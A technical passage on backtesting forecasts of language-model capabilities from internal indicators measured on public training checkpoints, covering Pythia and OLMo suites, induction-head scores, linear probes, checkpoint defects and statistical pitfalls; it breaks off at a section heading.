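# Backtesting Representation-Based Capability Forecasts on Open Training Checkpoints

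## What a backtest of a capability forecast is

A capability forecast is a prediction, made partway through a language model's training, of what the model will be able to do later in the same run. A backtest checks such a forecast against a run that has already ended. The tester takes an early copy of the model, computes a number from its internals, uses that number to predict later abilities, and records the prediction before looking at the later copies. The method works on any run whose developers published intermediate copies and the final model, as some research groups now do.

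### Steps, tokens, loss and checkpoints

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Training starts with random values for the function's adjustable numbers, called weights, and repeats many thousands of steps. Each step runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The prediction error is called the loss, and it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it gives the correct token a probability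 of one, the loss is zero.

Researchers count progress through a training run in steps or tokens. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of models released for research of this kind. Each step of their training covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and a run lasts 143,000 steps, about 300 billion tokens. Every 1,000 steps, the developers saved a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at that point.

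A checkpoint is a working model that anyone can load and run on text to see its predictions and intermediate results. As text passes through the model's layers, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, which depend on the text, while the weights stay the same for every text. An internal indicator is a number computed from activations or weights to predict later behavior. Many of the indicators in this field concern attention heads, the components that draw in information from earlier tokens as the model processes each token. Each head has an attention pattern, which sets how much it draws from each earlier position.

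In this literature, a capability is a measured behavior, defined by a task, a way of scoring it and a score that counts as success. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a very simple test, counting a capability as present if the model's most likely next token after a single prompt was correct. They applied this test to Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights), with ten runs at each size that differed in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at scattered points in training, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs acquired it, though still at different times.

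### Smooth loss, sudden abilities

The loss mostly falls along a smooth curve, and someone watching only that curve would not guess that particular abilities arrive abruptly. Most of the explanation is arithmetic. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that models pick up knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, roughly in order of how often the training text calls for them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, puts the idea into one line. If $q_i$ is a skill, $p_i$ the frequency with which text requires it, and $s$ a point in training, then

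$$\text{loss}(s) \approx \sum_{i:\ q_i \text{ not learned at } s} p_i.$$

If a skill matters for one token in a million, learning it lowers the total loss by one millionth, which is too small to see on a plot. Thousands of these small drops at different times make the loss curve look like a smooth slope. But on a test made up entirely of tokens that need the skill, the model goes from failure to success. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the same point about arithmetic in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, writing that its emergence would be "microscopic on the loss curve".

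The formula is a toy model, and Michaud and colleagues called their own evidence from real language models tentative. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) reports more direct evidence from a three-layer model trained on three-digit addition. The researchers split the loss by token and by direction of movement in weight space, then grouped tokens whose losses fell together. When they split the loss by token alone, no group improved suddenly after step 1,000, where the average loss goes flat. When they also split it by direction, about 36% of the groups did, and one group consisted almost entirely of sums that require carrying a digit. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia showed similar jumps for particular grammatical constructions. Both models are tiny, and the method needs checkpoints much closer together than those from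 large public runs.

None of this gives advance warning, though. Splitting the loss into finer parts shows more precisely when a model acquired a skill, but the loss on that skill falls only when the model acquires it. Softer scoring does not always help either. Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct answer instead of scoring answers as right or wrong, and that probability stayed very small until the checkpoint where the capability appeared.

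### Why an internal measurement might change first

A forecast needs a signal that changes before the ability appears. One reason to look for it inside the model is that some abilities have parts, which may form first. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared in a text and the model has just read "Ada" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". As Olsson and colleagues describe the mechanism, it takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, adds information about the preceding token to each token, so the position of "Lovelace" also holds information about "Ada". The induction head then searches for positions holding information about "Ada" and copies the token it finds there. The previous-token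 head cannot copy anything on its own, so it can exist in a model that still fails every copying test, and a measurement of attention patterns would detect it. More generally, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), a study of how skills build on one another, cites evidence from language-model checkpoints that models master component tasks before the composite tasks that depend on them.

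A model can also partly develop an ability before using it. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) reports one such case in a small reasoning model. When the model answered 2.5% of new two-hop questions correctly, an internal measure of its sensitivity to content was 93.25, above the boundary of 89.5 that the experimenters had set in advance. This is a narrow margin at a single point in training, and it does not establish that the internal measure predicted anything.

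The hope dates from 2022 and 2023, and from networks far smaller than any commercial model. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks to report whether a few relevant positions in a random string, say 3 out of 50, held an odd or an even number of minus signs. The error typically stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped sharply. They proved that in one idealized network the error is at least 49% for nearly all the time before success. The weights had nevertheless been moving toward the relevant positions all along, which could be seen by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start. Barak and colleagues called functions of the weights that predict the time to success "progress measures". Earlier the same year, Olsson and colleagues had followed 34 transformers (the architecture behind most language models) through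 training. Induction heads formed in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in, as the models became sharply better at using earlier text to predict later text. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then analyzed the inner workings of a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. It had memorized its training examples by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but its error on unseen sums stayed high until around epoch 9,400, when it suddenly fell. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. In between, while the test loss was flat, the network had been gradually building a general method based on trigonometric identities.

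### The five steps

The word "backtest" comes from finance. *Backtesting & Simulation*, a CFA Institute reading for investment analysts, describes backtesting as asking how a strategy would have performed if someone had used it in the past. The rest of the vocabulary comes from forecasting. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines the forecast origin as the last known data point, from which forecasting begins, and the horizon as the length of time ahead that the forecast covers.

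1. Fix a forecast origin: the last checkpoint whose information the forecaster may use. Suppose it is step 20,000 of a Pythia run, about 42 billion tokens in.
2. Measure the indicator at that checkpoint, and at earlier ones if the rule calls for a trend.
3. State the prediction in a form that can turn out wrong. "This model will continue repeated sequences correctly by step 30,000" qualifies, and "the ability is on its way" does not.
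4. Reveal the later checkpoints and run the behavioral test on them.
5. Score the prediction, and score some cheap alternative beside it.

Hewamalage and colleagues recommend comparing a forecast with the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. If a capability is absent at the forecast origin, the naive forecast is that it will stay absent, which is correct at every checkpoint until the capability appears. A forecaster can therefore score well without ever predicting a change, so a good score means little unless it beats this baseline. A forecast from the training loss is a more demanding comparison, since every developer already has the loss.

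Testers can also move the origin forward through the run and repeat the backtest at each checkpoint, which is called a rolling origin. This gives them more forecasts to score, but also more chances for later information to leak into an earlier forecast.

Backtesting on a training run differs from backtesting on a stock market in two ways. Researchers can repeat a training run with a new seed to see what else might have happened, if they can afford it, whereas the market's past happened only once. The tester must also be trusted to make the forecast before looking at the later checkpoints, because these are usually on the same public server as the early ones. For this reason, some researchers preregister by first putting their predictions in a dated record.

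### Correlating, coming first, predicting

An indicator may correlate with a behavior, change before the behavior does, or predict the behavior in a case that nobody used to find the indicator. These three claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

Correlation is the easiest evidence to gather. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had only 15 points in time for their large models, so two changes falling in the same interval were weak evidence of a link. They got stronger evidence by intervening. When they altered the architecture so that one-layer models could form induction heads, the improvement in using earlier text appeared in those models too. That supports a causal link, but a cause that appears in the same interval as its effect can't be used to forecast it. Baherwani and colleagues found something similar when they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads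 from the first checkpoint with a capability into the checkpoint just before it. The earlier model recovered most of the missing performance, so the patterns were evidently what it lacked. But the patterns had appeared between the same two checkpoints as the capability, and the experimenters chose the 16 heads when they already had the later checkpoint.

A rule can rank training runs almost perfectly by when an ability emerges and still be useless for forecasting, because it gives too little warning. Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, identical except for the seed, in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint with predictions registered in dated public commits. One forecasting rule was triggered when the previous-token head appeared, and the other when the training loss crossed a threshold. Howe chose the threshold after seeing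 the outcomes, to give the loss rule its best chance. Both rules ranked the runs by when induction emerged with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The median warning was 975 steps for the head rule but only 50 for the loss rule, which was in effect detecting induction as it emerged. Howe had registered rank correlation as the only basis for comparing the rules, and reported that this was the wrong choice.

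Changing before an ability appears is a stronger property, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because the step counter and anything else that climbs steadily through training also rise before every late ability. Nanda and colleagues' two main progress measures also depend on hindsight. They keep or delete five particular frequencies in the network's output, and those frequencies were read off the finished network, so the measures could not have been computed this way at epoch 5,000. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the change will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says researchers usually work out the mechanism at the end of training and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints.

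A prediction must be tested on a new case, which may be a fresh seed, another model family or a different capability. Success on a fresh seed does not guarantee success on the other two. The test also needs runs in which the capability never appears, because a warning sign that occurs in every run will precede the capability whenever it does appear. Howe criticizes earlier work for offering early-warning signs without scoring them this way, and calls such signs "weather lore". That criticism seems fair to most of the studies from 2022 and 2023, though they aimed to explain transitions and did explain some.

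### The case for trying

Developers can already predict a model's final loss well from its size and computing budget, using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier runs. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls for similar predictions of capabilities, biases and safety-relevant behavior. It proposes three marks of progress toward a science of training, in increasing order of difficulty. The first is predicting a property of a model before its run finishes, and ideally before it begins. The second is intervening in a run that is heading somewhere undesirable. The third is designing a procedure that reliably produces properties chosen beforehand. Each requires everything the previous one did and more, so prediction has to come first. Reliable prediction is useful even before the other two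 are achieved, because it can help developers avoid a failed run or change the data before a harmful behavior sets in.

A forecast from checkpoints can be made only after training has begun and someone has paid for it up to the forecast origin. In return, the forecast can use information from the run itself, which may help predict differences that a formula based only on size, data and budget cannot. Baherwani and colleagues' ten runs at each size shared a setup but differed in when, or whether, an ability appeared. Such a formula would give all ten the same forecast.

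Biderman and colleagues warn that someone could predict well by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing why the curve holds. They count this as an opaque success of the kind they are arguing against. A safety team with a model in training might reasonably prefer an unexplained alarm to none, but it would be hard to know when to trust the alarm, because there is little reason to expect it to work on a run unlike the ones that produced it. With an indicator such as the previous-token head, there is at least a reason to expect it to appear before the ability it is supposed to predict.

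## The public checkpoint series and their defects

To check whether a previous-token head forms before the ability it supports, a tester needs a training run whose developers saved the weights before the change, after it, and preferably a few times in between. Until 2023, hardly any public run met this requirement. When Biderman and colleagues released Pythia, they counted 30 checkpoints for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT, based on the model with the fewest in each family. Every Pythia model has 154. Other checkpoint suites (released families of models with many checkpoints each) have appeared since, and each suits some backtests better than others.

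### Pythia and its extra seeds

EleutherAI, an open research group, trained Pythia in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the suite now also includes models of 14 and 31 million. Each of the eight original sizes comes in two versions, one trained on the Pile, a collection of English text with 334 billion tokens, and the other on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, which has 207 billion. The developers saved checkpoints at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000.

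Within a version, all sizes train on the same text in the same order, and a public tool rebuilds the exact batch for any step, so a tester knows what each model had trained on by the forecast origin. The tester can also change the text used after that point. Biderman and colleagues reran the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most pronouns in the text switched to feminine forms, and the resulting models showed less gender bias on a targeted benchmark. If the original and altered runs behave differently after the same forecast origin, a forecast that ignores the new text can be right about only one of them.

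The deduplicated models train on 300 billion tokens, but their dataset contains only 207 billion, so from about step 99,000 they train on text they have already seen. Biderman and colleagues found no evidence that the second pass hurt benchmark scores. Still, a rule fitted to the first two-thirds of such a run is fitted on new text and then applied to a period of training on repeated text.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) adds nine training runs at each of the five smallest sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). With the originals, that makes ten runs per size, each with the full 154 checkpoints. A new seed changes both the starting weights and the batches. Because the training software shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, each seed also produces sequences that appear in no other run. The code, the settings and the Pile stayed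 the same. The project stopped at 410 million parameters because computing power was limited.

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for outliers among the ten runs at each model size, using four benchmarks where the models beat guessing. Only seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters had final scores more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and they were also the only runs whose loss spiked during training. A backtest could reasonably include them, since an alarm that works only on normal runs isn't very useful, but the tester should decide before looking at the results.

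### OLMo, LLM360 and the newer suites

The OLMo models come from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training text along with the weights. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was trained on about 4 trillion tokens in its first stage, some thirteen times as many as in a full Pythia run. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, chose it for a comparison with brain scans because they knew of no better open model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints. Its first checkpoint is at step 150. Each OLMo 2 step covers roughly 4 million tokens, about twice as many as a Pythia step, so this checkpoint comes after about 0.6 billion tokens, which the suite's labels round to 1 billion.

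OLMo 3 has 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes its training as three stages, the first for general language, the second for reasoning and the third for long contexts. If a forecaster uses a first-stage checkpoint to predict behavior at the end of the third stage, training changes twice in between. No measurement of the checkpoint could reveal those changes in advance, so the forecaster also needs the training schedule.

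LLM360, another open-model project, released Amber and Crystal. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) considered both for *Learning to Read Out*, a study that needed dense early checkpoints, but used neither. Amber's checkpoints are numbered 0 to 359 instead of by training step, so a tester has to work out the token count for each. Crystal has separate series for different phases of training and needs custom loading code. He and colleagues also passed over several models with much sparser checkpoints, including TinyLlama, whose first intermediate checkpoint comes at 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3, which has one every 94 billion, almost a third of a Pythia run. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so in both models they had probably formed before the first intermediate checkpoint.

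Two smaller suites offer several seeds outside the Pythia family. The older one, Open-GPT2, has five seeds at each of two sizes and 600 checkpoints per run. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) introduces the other, Parc, which has six seeds each of a transformer, a state-space model (Mamba) and a modern recurrent network (RWKV). Models with the same seed train on the same text at the same steps whatever their architecture, so testers can check whether an indicator is specific to transformers. Parc's runs are short, at 4,000 steps or about 2 billion tokens.

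In 2026 He and colleagues released five training runs of a 31-million-parameter Pythia-style model. The runs start from the same weights, train on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data in Pythia's order, and differ only in learning-rate settings. Howe also released the test code and the synthetic-language runs behind the induction forecasts. The synthetic-language runs include blocked runs, which Howe designed so that induction could not form, to measure how often false alarms occur. No other public suite has blocked runs. The closest equivalent is in PolyPythias, where some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence in Baherwani and colleagues' test. But those models might have learned it with more training, so an alarm on one of them might have been early instead of false.

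| Suite | Sizes (parameters) | Checkpoints per run, and the earliest | Runs per size | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B, ten sizes | 154, from step 0, then 1, 2, 4 … 512 | 1, plus 1 on deduplicated text for the eight largest | The Pile, with a tool that rebuilds each batch |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 154, from step 0 | 10, counting the original | The Pile, with each seed's shuffled order |
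| OLMo (2024) | 7B | Fewer before step 1,000 than OLMo 2 | No seed series | Public |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, among others | At least 32 in stage 1, from step 150 | No seed series | Public, about 4 trillion tokens in stage 1 |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | Three stages; none between steps 0 and 1,000 | No seed series | Public, 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Amber | 7B | 360, numbered by order and not by step | No seed series | Public |
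| Crystal | 7B | Separate series for each phase | No seed series | Public, with code mixed in |
| Open-GPT2 | 124M, 355M | 600 | 5 | OpenWebText |
| Parc | 130M to 169M, three architectures | 73 | 6 per architecture | OpenWebText, same order across architectures |
| 31M runs (2026) | 31M | 16, from step 0 | 1 for each of five recipes | First 10 billion tokens in Pythia's order |

### How precisely a checkpoint dates an event

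Pythia runs have no public checkpoint between step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and step 1,000 (2.10 billion tokens). Induction heads appear in that gap. Howe tested copying in five Pythia models and found it essentially absent at step 512 and strong at step 1,000. Readers cannot tell from the public files whether copying arrived at step 530 or step 980.

The gap blurs lead times even more than dates, because an alarm has an uncertain date too. Let $a_0$ be the last checkpoint at which the indicator is still below its threshold and $a_1$ the first at which it is above. Let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be the same two checkpoints for the capability. The true lead time $L$ then satisfies

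$$b_0 - a_1 < L < b_1 - a_0.$$

Suppose the indicator is below its threshold at step 256 and above it at step 512, and the capability first appears at the step 1,000 checkpoint. The lead time is more than 0 and less than 744 steps, so it could be as short as a single step or as long as about 1.5 billion tokens. If a paper reports "one checkpoint of warning", the lead time could be anywhere in this range. The formula also assumes that neither measurement falls back after crossing its threshold, but Howe found that the 70-million-parameter model partly lost its induction ability late in training.

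Many studies widen the gaps further by testing only some of the checkpoints. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tracked how well Pythia models separate the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They tested most model sizes at 20 checkpoints, with none between steps 10,000 and 25,000. They saw marked shifts at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the first could have begun at any time after step 512. Howe's sweep of OLMo 2 similarly skips from 1 billion tokens to 21 billion, although the 7-billion-parameter model has public checkpoints in between, at steps 600, 700, 850, 900 and 1,000.

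A tester who needs more closely spaced checkpoints can train a new small model on Pythia's data and save it more often. He et al. trained a 31-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens in about 21 hours on one GPU, so the first thousand Pythia steps would take under five hours for a model of that size. Their own run has the same gap as Pythia because they saved no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,024. Retraining a 12-billion-parameter model would take much more compute.

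### Counting independent runs

A backtest on ten PolyPythias runs can easily produce 1,540 measurements, one for each checkpoint of each run. They are not 1,540 pieces of evidence, because a model at step 50,000 is mostly the model it was at step 49,000. If there are $n$ runs with $m$ checkpoints each, and any two checkpoints of a run have correlation $\rho$ on the measured quantity, the effective number of independent measurements is

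$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $n = 10$, $m = 154$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this gives about 11. The formula is a simplification, since neighboring checkpoints resemble each other more than distant ones do, but the order of magnitude is right. An ability emerges once in a run, so each run supplies one data point on emergence time, however many checkpoints it has.

Different models can also behave almost identically. Howe's five models cover three sizes and both versions of the Pile, yet copying jumped between the same two checkpoints in all five. Howe takes this as a sign that their shared batch size and sequence length determine the timing. Predicting a jump by step 1,000 for every model, without using any model's internals, would have been correct all five times. Michaelov and colleagues found that, from step 80 on, the probabilities any two Parc models gave to words in ordinary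 sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether the models differed in seed or in architecture. For testing a forecast of those probabilities, 18 runs therefore provide little more evidence than one.

Other behaviors vary more between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often runs of the same size picked the same answers to multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from around step 10,000 to the end. Runs with nearly equal accuracy were therefore getting different questions right, so there are real differences between seeds for a forecast about individual questions to predict.

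Howe concluded that public suites cannot test forecasts for individual runs because "there is one run per config". This is wrong for the sizes Howe measured (70, 160 and 410 million parameters), since PolyPythias had offered ten runs at each for more than a year. The claim holds for Pythia models with 1 billion or more parameters, if the deduplicated versions, which trained on different text, are not counted as second runs.

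For induction heads, the conclusion may still hold, but for a different reason. In Howe's 30 runs, the slowest took 1.31 times as many steps as the fastest to acquire induction. If ten Pythia runs had the same spread around step 750, they would all acquire it between about steps 655 and 860. That range is inside the gap between checkpoints, so all ten would appear to acquire induction at the same time. A stricter test of the ability spreads out the acquisition times, as Baherwani and colleagues' results show. A per-run backtest on public Pythia checkpoints is therefore possible at five model sizes, with at most ten runs each, provided the runs acquire the ability far enough apart to fall between different checkpoints.

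### Identical files under different labels

A backtest also relies on the file labeled step 5,000 containing the model from step 5,000, and in one widely used copy of Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion parameters) it did not. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a single-author preprint on probing six Pythia sizes, describes the check that caught the problem. Xun computed a hash of the weights in every file, a short code that is always the same for identical contents and practically never the same for different ones. A rule fixed before the study produced any results required every checkpoint of a model to have a different hash, and the 2.8B files broke that rule.

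Xun describes two faults. Files with different step labels contained identical weights, and files from the standard version matched those of the deduplicated version at the same step. Because of the first fault, every indicator and behavioral test will be flat across the affected steps, and the naive forecast of "no change" will appear perfectly accurate. The second makes two supposedly different runs identical at the affected steps. Ordinary checks miss both faults because the files have the right size and load without error.

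Xun cites two outside accounts in support, both from early 2026. According to a March 6 entry on EleutherAI's issue tracker, the 2.8B checkpoints are the same from step 0 to step 6,300. Pythia has no checkpoint at step 6,300, so the upper end of that range is unclear. In a February 25 post about reproducing the 2.8B model's training, William Li traces five generations of copies. According to Xun, the post shows that the original generation is intact and the fifth is faulty. Xun then switched to a verified copy and pinned the exact version that the code would load. Anyone using Pythia-2.8B should do the same, and older results on that model are hard to interpret unless the researchers recorded which copy they used.

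### A stray checkpoint and rounded numbers

Hashing finds only exact duplicates. In Pythia-1B, He and colleagues came across a different fault at step 116,000 while studying the unembedding matrix, or readout, the last set of weights, which turns the model's final activations into a score for every possible next token. They decoded activations from one checkpoint with the readout of another. With activations from step 47,000, the loss was 2.50 nats using the readout from step 102,000, 5.55 using the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 using the one from step 130,000. Activations from the end of training gave the same spike, while the smaller Pythia-160M gave none. The readout at step 116,000 is plainly out of line with its neighbors, although this does not show that the model performs badly with its own activations. An indicator based on sudden changes in the weights could easily be triggered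 there. Michaelov and colleagues found a similar outlier in Open-GPT2, a single checkpoint at step 256,000 of one run of the larger model.

Numerical precision is a less visible hazard. Pythia's training recipe, which He and colleagues followed for their small runs, does part of its arithmetic in half precision, using 16-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones. Half precision keeps about three significant digits. Near 20, an ordinary token score, the representable numbers are 1/64 apart, so two candidate tokens whose scores differ by 0.01 can tie. The result of a test that looks only at the top token then depends on how the software breaks ties. For weights near 0.1, the steps are about 0.00006 wide, and a file stored in half precision loses any smaller change between one checkpoint and the next.

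Running the model in 32-bit arithmetic removes the ties, but it cannot restore digits that were never saved in the checkpoint file. Indicators based on small differences between neighboring checkpoints may therefore still be unreliable. Using the same precision for every checkpoint at least avoids mistaking a change of format for a change in the model.

### When the first checkpoints are missing

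The gaps in OLMo's public checkpoints are early in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), which compares Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models of about a billion parameters, notes that the earliest OLMo checkpoints have limited availability. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues studied word forms, testing, for instance, whether a model prefers "I love books" to "I love book". In Pythia, the preference began to develop by about 100 million tokens, or around step 48. OLMo 3 has no public checkpoints from that period, so the onset cannot be observed there.

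Missing checkpoints can also distort what a method finds in the remaining ones. He et al. fitted a single dictionary to 32 checkpoints at once to decompose the readout into recurring directions, called features (24,576 of them for Pythia-1B). They sorted the features by when each was strong. In Pythia-1B, 24.1% were early-decaying, meaning strong near the start of training and weaker later. OLMo 2 had few of these, which looked like a difference in how the two families learn.

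The Pythia record begins at step 0 and the OLMo 2 record at step 150. To see how much that mattered, He and colleagues fitted a new dictionary to Pythia-1B, again with 32 checkpoints but starting at step 256. The share of early-decaying features fell from 24.1% to 0.02% for the same model. The fitting caused this drop, because when they kept the original dictionary and only ignored its values before step 256, 25.4% of features still counted as early-decaying. The decline was still visible after step 256, but a dictionary fitted without the first checkpoints did not pick out the features that declined.

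This is one refit of one model, and its results still differ from OLMo 2's. In the late-starting dictionary, 91% of features peaked at the first available checkpoint and never fell below half their peak, whereas most OLMo 2 features peaked late. The labels also depend on the checkpoint record, because He and colleagues divided each suite's span of training on a logarithmic scale, so the "early" part ended at step 62 in Pythia and at step 3,197 in OLMo 2. If an indicator fitted on Pythia disappears on OLMo 2, a forecaster should first cut the Pythia record to start where the OLMo 2 record does, refit, and see whether the indicator disappears there too.

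## Internal measurements used as early indicators

Researchers have tried half a dozen kinds of internal indicator on checkpoints. These indicators differ mainly in how much the forecaster has to know beforehand. They range from narrow scores for one step of an already understood mechanism to broad measures that reduce thousands of activations to a single number without targeting a particular ability.

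### Attention scores for induction heads

The prefix-matching score measures how closely an attention head behaves like an induction head. The usual prompt is a string of random tokens followed by an exact copy of the same string. Because the tokens are random, nothing the model knows about ordinary language helps it continue the copy. Suppose the string has 50 tokens. When the model processes position $i$ in the second half, the earlier copy of the current token is at position $i-50$, and an induction head attends to the token after that, at $i-49$. Let $A_{i,j}$ be the share of a head's attention that goes from position $i$ to position $j$. The head's prefix-matching score (PM) and previous-token score (PT) are then

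$$PM = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=51}^{100} A_{i,\,i-49}, \qquad PT = \frac{1}{99}\sum_{i=2}^{100} A_{i,\,i-1}.$$

Each head has a prefix-matching score and a previous-token score. Both are average shares of attention, so they lie between 0 and 1. For each checkpoint, Howe took the highest prefix-matching score among all heads and the highest previous-token score among heads in the early layers.

It is easy to define the prefix-matching score using the wrong position. A page by Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, defines it by attention to "the tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats". Taken literally, that is the token before the earlier copy, and a good induction head would score close to zero on it. The score also measures only where a head attends, not whether the head then raises the probability of the token it attends to, so a high score does not replace a behavioral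 test.

These scores take little compute because they need only one pass of a few prompts through the model, with the attention patterns saved, and no training. Howe ran an entire project, including training 118 small language models, on one consumer graphics card.

The threshold is harder to set because the right value depends on the length of the prompt. Howe's alarm goes off when the previous-token score reaches 0.10. In ten blocked runs whose training text contained no repetition, the score never rose above 0.061, so 0.10 left some margin. But a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far gives the previous token half of its attention at position 2, a third at position 3 and a hundredth at position 100. Its previous-token score is therefore 0.042 on a 100-token prompt and 0.117 on a 25-token prompt. The second score would set off the alarm although the head has learned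 nothing.

One way to score an attention head is to compare it with a head that spreads its attention evenly. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, does this with a ratio called selectivity. It uses 2,000 prompts of 256 tokens, each of which contains the pair A B somewhere and ends with A again. Selectivity is the head's attention to the target position, here B, divided by the baseline $1/(T-k)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of target positions. A head that gives B a fifth of its attention has a selectivity of 51. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit at a selectivity of at least 50, and as a previous-token head at a selectivity of at least 100.

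The published formula cannot exactly match the code. Attention never exceeds 1, so the formula limits selectivity on these prompts to 255, yet Xu reports previous-token values of a million and more. Dividing by the head's actual attention to the other positions would produce values that large. Xu also mentions that early Pythia-1B checkpoints have baseline attention values too small for 16-bit arithmetic, which supports this explanation. Anyone reusing the thresholds should check the code first.

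Xu set the threshold of 50 on the fully trained Pythia-410M, where disabling every head above it reduced performance on the induction prompts to zero. Xu then applied the same threshold to three models of about a billion active parameters. A later check found that the heads above 50 accounted for 94% to 100% of the effect in those models, but the models scored only 1% to 5% on these prompts with all their heads working, so there was little effect to account for. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* applies such screens to intermediate checkpoints, using the same synthetic prompts for every model. This makes the models comparable, but it only shows when a head starts responding to synthetic prompts, and heads may start helping with ordinary text earlier or later.

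### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from a model's activations. The tester chooses a property, say whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and collects texts with known labels. The model processes each text, and the tester records the activations $a$ at one layer and one token position. A small classifier then learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

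comes out near 1 for texts with the property and near 0 for the others. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

A probe is usually scored by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) on texts it was not trained on. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a random text with the property than to a random text without it, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two texts with the property, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two texts without it. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Calculating the AUROC doesn't require a cutoff for the probe's output, but using it as an alarm still requires choosing the AUROC value that triggers the alarm.

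Xun trained a separate probe for each of 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task. At every model size, the AUROC was at least 0.990 from the first checkpoint studied, at step 1,000. Because the AUROC was already near its maximum at that checkpoint, it cannot be used to tell when later changes happen.

A probe may also reach scores that high by learning the answers itself, using the activations only to identify each word. To test for this with a control task, researchers give each word a random label, keep that label wherever the word appears, and train an identical probe on the random labels. The probe can succeed on the control only by memorizing words, so the informative figure is the gap between the real and control scores.

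A probe may also succeed because the property is visible in the input text, even if the model has learned nothing. Random weights scramble the input but do not erase it, so a probe can often read simple properties from an untrained network. The baseline is the same probe on a model with random weights. Pythia provides one at step 0, but Xun's eight checkpoints begin at step 1,000 and include no untrained model. OLMo 2's public checkpoints begin at step 150, so a tester would have to generate the random weights from the published settings.

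Training a probe is quick once the activations are saved, but the tester has to choose the property, the texts, the layer, the token position and how strongly to regularize the probe. Xun's whole study took about 240 hours on a machine with two data-center GPUs, or 75 minutes per combination, but that includes a second experiment, in which Xun pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found and measured whether the model's answers changed. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within the range produced by pushes in random directions. A probe can therefore detect information that the model uses little or not at all.

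### RankMe and other geometric measures

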